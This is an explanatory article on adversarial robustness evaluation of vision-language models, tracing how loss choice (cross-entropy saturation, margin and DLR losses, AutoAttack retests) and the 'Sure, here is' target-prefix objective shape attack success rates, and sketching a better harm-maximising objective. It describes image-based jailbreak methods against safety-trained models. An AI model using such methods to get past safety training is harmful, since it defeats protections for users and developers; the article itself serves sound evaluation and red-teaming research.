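# How the choice of attack objective affects measured robustness of multimodal models

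## What a robustness score for a vision-language model measures

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use such models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered to make a model misbehave, often with changes too small for a person to notice. Misbehaviour can mean a false caption, a wrong answer, or harmful text that the developer trained the model to refuse to write. A robust model keeps behaving properly on such images.

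Nobody can try every possible alteration of an image, so evaluators estimate robustness by attacking the model. They search for a damaging alteration, feed the altered image to the model and check the output. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack meets the success criterion. A low ASR, usually taken as evidence that the model is robust, may equally result from a search that had the wrong objective or was done poorly.

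### From pixels to words

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector of numbers, called features, for each patch. A connector converts these features into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using both the image and text vectors.

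*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open VLM in which the connector is a single matrix. The encoder $g$ turns an image $X_v$ into features $Z_v = g(X_v)$, and a trained matrix $W$ turns the features into "visual tokens" $H_v$:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

Newer models elaborate on this. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, describes a two-layer connector that merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. Its models also take features from three depths of the encoder and add them inside the first three layers of the language model, so an image has several ways in. The connector can be tiny next to what it connects: *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports joining a 400-million-parameter encoder to a frozen language model of 743 billion parameters with a connector of only 50 million. (Developers of most current VLMs train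 the encoder and the language model together instead.)

According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the Qwen 2.5 VL models treat patch vectors in the context the same way as word vectors. But a text token must be one of the vectors in a fixed vocabulary, whereas a visual token can be any vector that some image produces.

Every operation along this route is differentiable, so an attacker who holds the model's weights can compute how a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower the probability of any output word. The attacker uses these slopes, together called the gradient, to decide which way to change all the pixels at once. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values the attacker can change.

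Text is harder to attack with gradients because tokens are discrete. When the gradient points towards a helpful vector, there is usually no word at that spot, so the attacker has to try substitutions instead. Images are easier to search because the gradient guides the attacker through the options, not because there are more of them. Thirty free tokens already allow more combinations than any computer could try. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, accordingly call the continuous, high-dimensional image input a weak link.

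### What the attacker wants and may do

A robustness score means little without a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the threat model as a criterion for success, a distribution of goals from which the test cases come, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

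Access to the model is one such condition. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs to queries. Few people who attack a commercial product have white-box access. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies, of which 16 assumed white-box access and 36 assumed black-box access. Evaluators still value white-box attacks because they want to measure the worst case, and extra information can only help an attacker who uses it well.

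The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Common budgets are 4/255 and 8/255 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A stored image has 255 steps between these extremes, so 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ₂ norm), and numbers under one kind of limit do not convert into numbers under the other.

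Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack seeks one chosen output, and an untargeted attack seeks any wrong or disallowed one. Write $F$ for the model, $x$ for the image, $\delta$ for the change to it, and $L$ for a loss, a number that is small when the model's output is close to a given text. In the formulation of Jain and colleagues the targeted attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

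while the untargeted attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{true}}) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to solve either problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the image and returns to the allowed budget after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool for image classifiers. In the untargeted form the update is

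$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

- $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps. The search starts from the original image $x$ or from a random point close to it.
- $L(\theta, x^t, y)$ is the loss for a model with weights $\theta$, given the current image and the reference output $y$.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels.
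- $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount, up or down.
- $\alpha$ is that amount, the step size.
- $S$ is the set of allowed changes, here all those within ε, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection. It takes any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original and puts it back at the boundary.

A targeted attack uses the same update with a minus sign before $\alpha$, and $y$ becomes the output that the attacker wants.

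PGD searches for a local maximum of the loss, and a higher one may exist elsewhere. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD does. Their networks, which classified handwritten digits and small photographs, were very different from a VLM. The conjecture also covers only how well PGD maximises the loss it is given, not whether that loss is the right one to maximise.

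### Counting successes

When the optimiser stops, the model writes a response $R$ to the prompt $P$, and a judge $J$ decides whether the response counts as a success (1) or not (0). The judge is a classifier or another language model, or in the crudest case a search for certain words. Over $n$ test cases

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the criterion that the evaluator actually cares about, for example whether an expert would find that the response breaks a stated policy. Suppose that by this criterion the attack truly succeeds in a share $p$ of cases. The judge catches a share TPR of the true successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures. The ASR will then come out, on average, at

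$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

In one example, two systems are equally vulnerable ($p = 0.5$), and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected attack success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge more often mistakes failed attacks for successes on the first system and successful attacks for failures on the second.

Real automatic judges can be much less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with human labels on 6,642 responses to text-only attacks and found accuracy only slightly better than chance. The sample contained only responses that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so this figure covers disputed cases and leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The judges' errors still had a large effect on ASR. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR,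 which samples many responses per prompt, had the lowest ASR after correction for false positives.

A robustness score also depends on how successes are counted. If each response has a probability $q$ of success and the evaluator samples $K$ of them, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-q)^K$. With $q = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, that is 98%. The value 392 comes from a published comparison, criticized by Chouldechova and colleagues, of two attacks on the text model Llama 2 13B Chat. One attack reached 89% by taking the best of 392 responses per prompt, while the other, GCG, reached 31% with a single response per prompt.

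### Objective, optimiser, criterion

An ASR therefore depends on three separate choices. The attack objective is the quantity the optimiser raises or lowers. The optimiser is the procedure, such as PGD with a given number of steps. The success criterion is the test the final output must pass.

The success criterion is awkward to optimise directly. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could be made to write toxic text. A response can't be checked for toxicity until the model has written it, one token at a time, so the gradient would have to pass back through one run of the model per token. The paper instead optimised the likelihood that the response begins with a particular harmful string, which needs only a single run. This is a form of what later work calls the target-prefix objective. The paper counted an attack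 as successful if the toxic words appeared anywhere in the output. In a few cases, neither measure matched what anyone would call success, as when Vicuna, a chat model, swore at the user and then explained that it was joking.

An evaluator can't tell from an ASR of zero alone where an attack failed, but can often tell by also checking the loss. If the loss barely moved, either the optimiser was too weak or the model resists the attack. If the loss fell close to its minimum and the judge still recorded no successes, the optimiser worked, and the problem is probably the objective or the judge.

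### Why a failed attack proves little

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the problem in mathematical form. The true adversarial risk of a model is its average loss when every input is the worst one within the budget:

$$L_{\text{true}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} \ell(x', y)\right]$$

Here $N_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of images within ε of $x$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one input. No one can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. What an evaluator measures is the loss at the point $f(x)$ that some particular attack $f$ happened to find:

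$$L_{\text{measured}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right] \le L_{\text{true}}$$

The inequality holds because $f(x)$ is one of the images in $N_\varepsilon(x)$, and no member of a set can exceed the set's maximum. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the two quantities "obscurity."

The same goes for success rates. If an attack works on 8% of cases, the best attack within the same threat model works on at least 8%. Robustness, the share of cases that no allowed image could break, is then at most 92%, and it might be nothing. More failed attacks do not raise that ceiling, and one better attack can bring it down. Uesato and colleagues retested a defence for image classifiers that had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, and a stronger attack took it to 0%. (The bound also assumes a judge without false alarms. A judge that flags harmless text can push the measured ASR above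 the true one.)

### The 2023 test with known answers

Carlini and colleagues ran into this ambiguity. They first attacked three text models with two existing methods, ARCA and GBDA, which search for token sequences that lead to a chosen output. The attacker could change 30 tokens but not the marker that opens the model's turn, so the attacker had to control the response with tokens that did not directly precede it. ARCA's tokens, placed after the user's question, made GPT-2, an old model without safety training, produce the toxic text in 84% of cases. The rate was 61% for LLaMA and 8% for Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained against toxic output. GBDA's success rates were 16%, 10% and 1% for the same three models.

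The attack results suggested that Vicuna was close to robust. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, the team built test cases with known solutions. They placed every possible sequence of a few tokens before a short piece of Wikipedia text, or a random million sequences when there were too many to enumerate. They recorded which token GPT-2 produced next each time and chose the rarest as the target, which appeared about once in a million tries. Brute force had therefore already found an input that produced the target, so any attack that found none had missed a solution known to exist.

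| Tokens the attack may change | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA | Solved by brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as in the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% | 100% |

ARCA missed almost nine in ten solutions, and more than two thirds even with ten times as many tokens. The test has limits, because brute force was feasible only on GPT-2, the targets were rare words rather than toxic ones, and an attack that misses one-in-a-million inputs might still find common ones. It still showed that the 8% figure was not evidence that Vicuna was robust, though it did not prove that Vicuna was vulnerable.

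Attacks on images gave a very different result, succeeding in every case on all four model variants (LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4). The team made the whole path from pixels to output probabilities differentiable, started from random noise, and ran PGD for at most 500 steps on the same kind of objective, the likelihood of a harmful opening. The mean ℓ₂ size of the change was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the others. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, though by these averages the gap is three to four and a half times.

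The team set ε arbitrarily large and only reported afterwards how far the images had moved, so the 100% is not a score under a budget of 8/255. The comparison with text is also uncontrolled. Still, LLaVA and Mini GPT-4 both pass their visual tokens to a Vicuna language model, and Mini GPT-4 leaves Vicuna's weights unchanged. Safety training of the kind that had seemed to withstand text attacks failed completely when the attacker could use gradients to alter an image's pixels.

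Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would get harmful output from aligned text models too. GCG, which appeared later in 2023, had a 31% success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model with safety training. This supports their conjecture, although the model, prompts and judge all differ from those behind the 8% rate on Vicuna.

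## How loss functions misled evaluations of image classifiers

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers attacked such classifiers for years before VLMs became common, and they repeatedly called a defence robust when the attack had failed only because its loss was unsuitable. These mistaken evaluations are simple enough to work through by hand because a classifier makes one choice per image.

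### Cross-entropy and its gradient

A classifier with $K$ classes computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The usual loss, in training and in attacks, is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

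$$\text{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

An untargeted attacker tries to raise it. The term $-z_y$ has slope −1 with respect to $z_y$ and slope 0 with respect to every other logit. The logarithm of the sum has slope $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to $z_i$, which is just $p_i$. Adding the two gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

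and the chain rule carries this back to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. This is called loss saturation.

Suppose the logits are (20, 0, −2) and the first class is correct. The runner-up has a probability of about $2\times10^{-9}$, and the third class has about $3\times10^{-10}$. In exact arithmetic, the gradient still correctly points towards a lower first logit and higher second and third ones. But half precision, a 16-bit number format, has no positive number below about $6\times10^{-8}$, so all three gradient entries round to zero.

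Single precision (32 bits) can represent $2\times10^{-9}$ but not a number that close to 1, so $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and $p_y - 1$ becomes zero. The gradient keeps the terms for the two wrong classes but loses the term for the correct class, so it may point in the wrong direction.

Tiny gradients alone would not stop PGD, because its update uses only the sign of each gradient entry. An entry of 0.000000002 changes the pixel's value by a full step, just as an entry of 2 would. But the sign of zero is zero, so an entry of exactly zero leaves the pixel unchanged, whatever the step size.

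### Margin and ratio losses

The Carlini-Wagner loss, or margin loss, leaves out the exponentials and compares the correct class with its strongest rival:

$$\text{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

In the example it equals −20, and its gradient with respect to the logits is (−1, 1, 0). The gradient would be the same if the first logit were 200.

The margin loss is also positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, which isn't true of cross-entropy. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and the model gives the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) for one altered image and (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) for another. Cross-entropy is 0.92 for the first image and 0.80 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it will choose the first, even though the model misclassifies only the second. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) constructs a small three-class network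 in which the input with the highest cross-entropy is classified correctly. More precise arithmetic would not fix this problem, because the loss itself ranks the inputs wrongly.

The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

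$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to all logits, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the ratio unchanged. The table shows what happens when the logits in the example are ten times smaller.

| | Logits (20, 0, −2) | Logits (2, 0, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
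| Probability of the runner-up | 0.000000002 | 0.109 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.000000002 | 0.220 |
| Margin loss | −20 | −2 |
| DLR loss | −0.909 | −0.909 |

Dividing all of a classifier's logits by 10 never changes which one is highest. The original and rescaled classifiers therefore make the same decision on every image and are equally robust, yet an attack that uses cross-entropy as its loss may fail on the original and succeed on the rescaled one.

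Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published defence, a network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained in 2019 to recognise small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was almost completely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack work much better.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attacked this network with 100 steps of PGD and changed only the loss. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, was 79.1% with cross-entropy, 45.1% with the DLR loss and 40.1% with the margin loss. The network's accuracy without an attack was 81.3%.

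### Defensive distillation

Oversized logits had already misled evaluators of defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and colleagues, in 2016. The developer trains a network with its logits divided by a constant $T$ before the softmax, then trains a second network in the same way to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The second network learns to compensate for the division by making its logits about $T$ times larger, and they stay that large when the division is removed after training. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one with $T = 100$.

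An existing attack, which changes a few pixels of a handwritten digit to obtain a chosen wrong label, succeeded on 0.45% of images against the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner modified the attack to divide the logits by the distillation temperature $T$ before taking the gradient of the output probabilities. With this and a few other small changes, it succeeded on 96.4%. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network, so distillation apparently gave no protection.

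The original form of that attack shows that using logits directly is not enough to make an attack work. It avoided vanishing gradients but failed because it gave a change in the logit of a very unlikely class as much weight as a change in the logit of a likely one, and larger logits made this worse.

Carlini and Wagner's next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), compared seven objectives for targeted attacks on the same kind of digit images. The attack minimised the size of the change to the image plus a constant $c$ times the objective. It succeeded every time with a margin between logits. With the same margin computed from probabilities, it reached a randomly chosen target in only 44% to 74% of cases and the hardest target in 18% to 53%, depending on how it kept pixel values in range.

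Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but for random targets it needed changes 20% to 27% larger than the logit margin did. The paper calls it the worst performer of the seven, but it was worst only in the size of its changes, and only among the objectives that always succeeded. According to the researchers, it needed larger changes because no single value of $c$ suited it throughout the search. Under a fixed perturbation budget, some of those changes would exceed the limit, and the evaluator would record the attacks as failures.

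An older attack that used cross-entropy also failed against distilled networks, because the probabilities and gradients rounded to zero even in single precision. The attack worked again when its objective was the logit margin. But fast gradient sign, a one-step attack, still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

### AutoAttack and the retests of 2020

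Defences continued to appear with inflated scores, and Croce and Hein wanted a test that would not depend on its user's skill at tuning. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks on every image and counts the image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD on cross-entropy, untargeted.
- APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.
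- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

APGD (Auto-PGD) is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with steps of 2ε. At fixed checks during the run, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. After each halving, it restarts from the best image found so far.

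Croce and Hein retested 49 published models with AutoAttack. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, where the figures differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The table shows four CIFAR-10 models. Mądry and colleagues trained one on adversarial images, and two use variations on that method called bilateral and interpolation training. Pang and colleagues trained the fourth with a loss other than cross-entropy.

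| Robust accuracy (%) | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, untargeted DLR | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 44.3 | 44.0 |
| Interpolation training | 68.7 | 71.4 | 49.4 | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| Bilateral training | 66.9 | 69.6 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 26.9 |
| Replacement loss | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the model from Mądry and colleagues the loss hardly matters, and cross-entropy even beats the untargeted DLR loss. On the last model, an evaluator who relied on cross-entropy would have reported almost 90% for a network with no robustness at all. (The untargeted DLR attack had five random starts and cross-entropy only one, but extra starts are unlikely to explain a gap of 89 points.)

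A separate comparison tested each loss on 43 models with the same number of iterations and restarts. With APGD, average robust accuracy was 54.0% under cross-entropy, 49.5% under the margin loss and 48.5% under the DLR loss. Replacing APGD with the best fixed-step version of PGD raised these figures by one or two points. On average, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice between these two optimisers.

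For some models, changing the loss did not make gradient-based attacks reliable. A network by Xiao and colleagues had discontinuous outputs, so its gradients were of little use to an attacker. Its accuracy was 40% under attack with cross-entropy and 32% with the targeted DLR loss, but 20% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A longer run of Square Attack on 500 images reduced accuracy to 8%, well below the 18.5% measured with AutoAttack.

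Croce and Hein also attacked six models with a random component, three of them at two perturbation budgets, and cross-entropy did better than the DLR loss in all nine tests. An attack on a random model needs to cause misclassification by a clear margin, because the next run may reverse a narrow one. Raising cross-entropy keeps reducing the model's confidence in the correct class after the predicted label has changed.

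### How much numerical precision explains

Yu and colleagues consider rounding error the basic reason why attacks on cross-entropy overestimate robustness. To reduce it, they rescale the logits. The simplest way to do this is to divide the logits by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. Logits of (20, 0, −2) become (1, 0, −0.1), the probability of the correct class falls to 0.59, and cross-entropy has a usable gradient again. Their own method recalculates the best scale before each step.

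Rescaling the loss lowers robust accuracy under cross-entropy from 79.1% to 40.1% on the network by Atzmon and colleagues. On the 14 other CIFAR-10 networks attacked with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, it lowers robust accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points, so catastrophic rounding is apparently uncommon. Rounding also does not account for all of the overestimated robustness. On one of the 14 networks, the attack with the rescaled loss reduced accuracy to 47.1% in 100 iterations, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.8% using at least 4,900.

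### Present practice

According to Yu and colleagues, AutoAttack was still the de facto standard for evaluating image classifiers in 2025. Researchers continue to use it in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) takes its comparisons from RobustBench, a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports results for AutoAttack, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

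Papers that report AutoAttack results do not always run the full test, however. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Using fewer attacks and steps either makes a model look more robust or has no effect on the result.

Researchers have also looked for better losses. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong et al., 2025) combined eight, including four that earlier researchers had found by automated search. On 17 models from RobustBench, the combined attack succeeded on 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more images than APGD on cross-entropy with five restarts. When the researchers ran the eight losses separately, the best was always among the four found by automated search. The gains are small compared with those of 2020, perhaps because RobustBench is built around AutoAttack, so its models have already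 had to withstand several losses.

### From one label to a whole response

A VLM chooses each token much as a classifier chooses a label, with a logit for every token in its vocabulary and a softmax over them. The cross-entropy of a text $y_1, \dots, y_m$, given an image $x$ and a prompt $P$, is a sum over its tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, P, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term has the gradient derived above, so saturation and rounding can occur here too. They mainly affect untargeted attacks, which try to make a correct answer or caption less likely. Once a caption has begun, many of its tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are nearly certain and contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

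Targeted attacks are less prone to vanishing gradients. If the attacker in the three-class example targets the second label, the cross-entropy of that label is 20, and its gradient with respect to the logits is very nearly (1, −1, 0), which is as strong as the gradient of the margin loss. It fades only when the target becomes likely, and by then the attack has almost succeeded. This may be part of the reason why Carlini and colleagues could break all their VLMs in 2023 using only the likelihood of a harmful opening. Limited precision can still cause trouble if the software computes the probability before taking its logarithm, because a probability that has rounded to zero has no finite logarithm. Counting the exact zeros in the pixel gradient is a simple check for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

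The margin loss matches attack success exactly for image classifiers, but not for multimodal models that generate text. A classifier is wrong as soon as another logit exceeds the correct one. A captioning model that writes "couch" instead of "sofa" has also changed its top choice, but the caption is still right. Harmful answers can begin in many ways and take many forms, so an attack's success can't be judged from any single token's logit.

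AutoAttack tries every plausible wrong class, which has no direct equivalent for models that generate text. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels per image, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different 20-token responses. Evaluators have built attack ensembles for captioning models, but they must choose which wrong texts to target.

The results on randomised defences may be more relevant to VLMs than the rest of the 2020 retests. Many VLMs sample their tokens at random, so a harmful token that is only slightly more likely than the next will often not appear. An objective that gives no further reward once the harmful token is the most likely could therefore produce images that work on one run and fail on the next.

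## The target-prefix objective and how it fails

Many attacks that aim to make a VLM write harmful text do not optimise for harmful text at all. They raise the likelihood that the response begins with a fixed affirmative phrase, in the hope that a model that has begun to comply will carry on. The phrase is typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If its tokens are $y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_m$, the target-prefix objective for an image $x$ and a prompt $P$ is the cross-entropy of the phrase:

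$$L_{\text{prefix}}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y^\star_t \mid x, P, y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_{t-1})$$

The attacker computes each term as if the model had already written the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It lets the attacker place the whole phrase after the prompt, run the model once, and read off the probability of each target token at its position. The terms sum to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes the phrase when sampling, so a loss of 0.105 corresponds to a probability of 0.9.

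An image with a lower loss can be less likely to produce the target if the model always writes its most likely token, as Carlini and colleagues had their models do. Suppose one image gives the four tokens of a target probabilities of 0.3, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, for a loss of 1.23, and gives a refusal word a probability of 0.6 in the first position. A second image gives all four tokens a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 1.43. The first image has the lower loss, yet the model refuses every time because the refusal word is its most likely first token. With the second image, the model writes the whole target every time.

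To improve the image, the attacker follows the loss back to the pixels. As with a classifier, the slope with respect to the logits $z_t$ at position $t$ is $p_t - e_t$, where $p_t$ lists the probabilities over the vocabulary and $e_t$ has a 1 at the target token and 0 everywhere else. If the target token has probability 0.2 and a refusal word has 0.7, their slopes are −0.8 and 0.7, so a step that lowers the loss raises the first logit and lowers the second. The chain rule carries these slopes back through the language model to the visual tokens $H_v$, through the connector to the features $Z_v$, and through the encoder to the image:

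$$\nabla_x L_{\text{prefix}} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \left( \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial H_v}\, \frac{\partial H_v}{\partial Z_v}\, \frac{\partial Z_v}{\partial x} \right)^{\!\top} (p_t - e_t)$$

One backward pass computes the gradient of the whole sum. The sum stops at $m$, so nothing the model would write after the opening affects the loss or the gradient.

### Where the objective came from

People who jailbroke chatbots by hand, wording prompts to get around safety training, had already tried telling the model to start its answer with "sure", but this worked only some of the time. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues optimised inputs to make a model begin its answer with toxic text. They justified targeting only the opening by observing that once a model began with harmful output, it continued without further help from the attacker.

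A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the affirmative version standard with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a text attack that adds a string of tokens to the end of a request. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to list promising replacements for every token in the string, computes the exact loss for a random sample of them, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

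Zou and colleagues considered two other targets, a complete harmful answer and the first token alone. A request has many possible harmful answers, and the one the attacker picks may be unlikely for the model in question. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a string that would work on many. With the first token alone, an attack can make "Sure" likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead, so they had the target phrase repeat the request. They expected the phrase to put the model into a "mode" in which the harmful content would follow. On Vicuna, GCG produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours.

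Attacks on images began with a different objective. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) optimised an image to raise the likelihood of 66 complete derogatory sentences, with only the image as input. The resulting image also made models comply with harmful requests unrelated to those sentences. Optimising text tokens on the same loss for the same number of steps took about 12 times as much computation as optimising pixels.

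Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, used GCG's affirmative phrases in image attacks. They wanted an image that would make a VLM answer as its language model would have before safety training. An attacker may not have that earlier model, so they used affirmative replies as a proxy. They explained that training on such replies discourages an immediate refusal, and that the model "often" continues with the harmful content. They read the responses to 100 test requests themselves rather than relying on the loss, and reported success rates above 80% on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2.

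The target-prefix objective is appealing mostly for practical reasons. It takes little compute, has a gradient at every pixel, and needs no judge until the search is over. A judge's yes-or-no verdict on a finished answer provides no useful gradient for the search.

### The objective an attacker would want

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, wrote down the objective that an attacker would use if computation were free. Let $\mathcal{Y}_P$ be the set of all responses that count as harmful for the request $P$. The ideal loss is the negative logarithm of their total probability. Zhu and colleagues state it for text prompts, and for an image it becomes

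$$L_{\text{ideal}}(x) = -\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_P} p(y \mid x, P)$$

Because the sum is inside the logarithm, the loss is low as long as the model is likely to write some harmful response, no matter which. If the logarithm were inside the sum, every harmful response would have to be likely for the loss to be low. But the set contains far too many responses for the sum to be computed.

The probability of the opening is also a sum over complete responses:

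$$p(y^\star \mid x, P) = \sum_{c} p(y^\star \oplus c \mid x, P)$$

where $c$ runs over every possible continuation and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. This sum includes harmless continuations and leaves out harmful responses that begin in some other way.

Write $a$ for the probability of the opening, $h$ for the probability of harm once the model has written it, and $h'$ for the probability of harm when the model starts differently. The total probability of harm is

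$$a\,h + (1-a)\,h'$$

and the target-prefix objective depends only on $a$. The table compares two made-up inputs.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening, $a$ | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Harm after the opening, $h$ | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Harm without the opening, $h'$ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Target-prefix loss, $-\log a$ | 0.105 | 1.204 |
| Total probability of harm | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Ideal loss | 2.408 | 1.273 |

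An attacker who keeps the input with the lowest target-prefix loss will choose A, although B is three times as likely to produce harm. Optimising A further would hardly help, because even if the opening became certain and nothing else changed, A's probability of harm would rise only from 0.09 to 0.10.

A result by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, shows what the gradient lacks. Let $\psi(y)$ measure how harmful a response is, with zero for a harmless one. Then

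$$\nabla_x \log \mathbb{E}[\psi(Y)] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla_x \log p(Y \mid x, P)\right], \qquad \pi(y) \propto p(y \mid x, P)\,\psi(y)$$

The proof takes one line. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and dividing by the expected harm turns the products $p\,\psi$ into the weights $\pi$. (Xu and colleagues apply the result to text, where the input is not really differentiable. Pixels meet the condition much better.)

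If $\psi$ is 1 for every harmful response and 0 for the rest, the left side is the direction that lowers the ideal loss fastest. The right side shows that this direction is an average over complete harmful responses, each weighted in proportion to its current probability. For input B, harmful responses that start with the target phrase get three quarters of the weight, and those that start some other way get one quarter.

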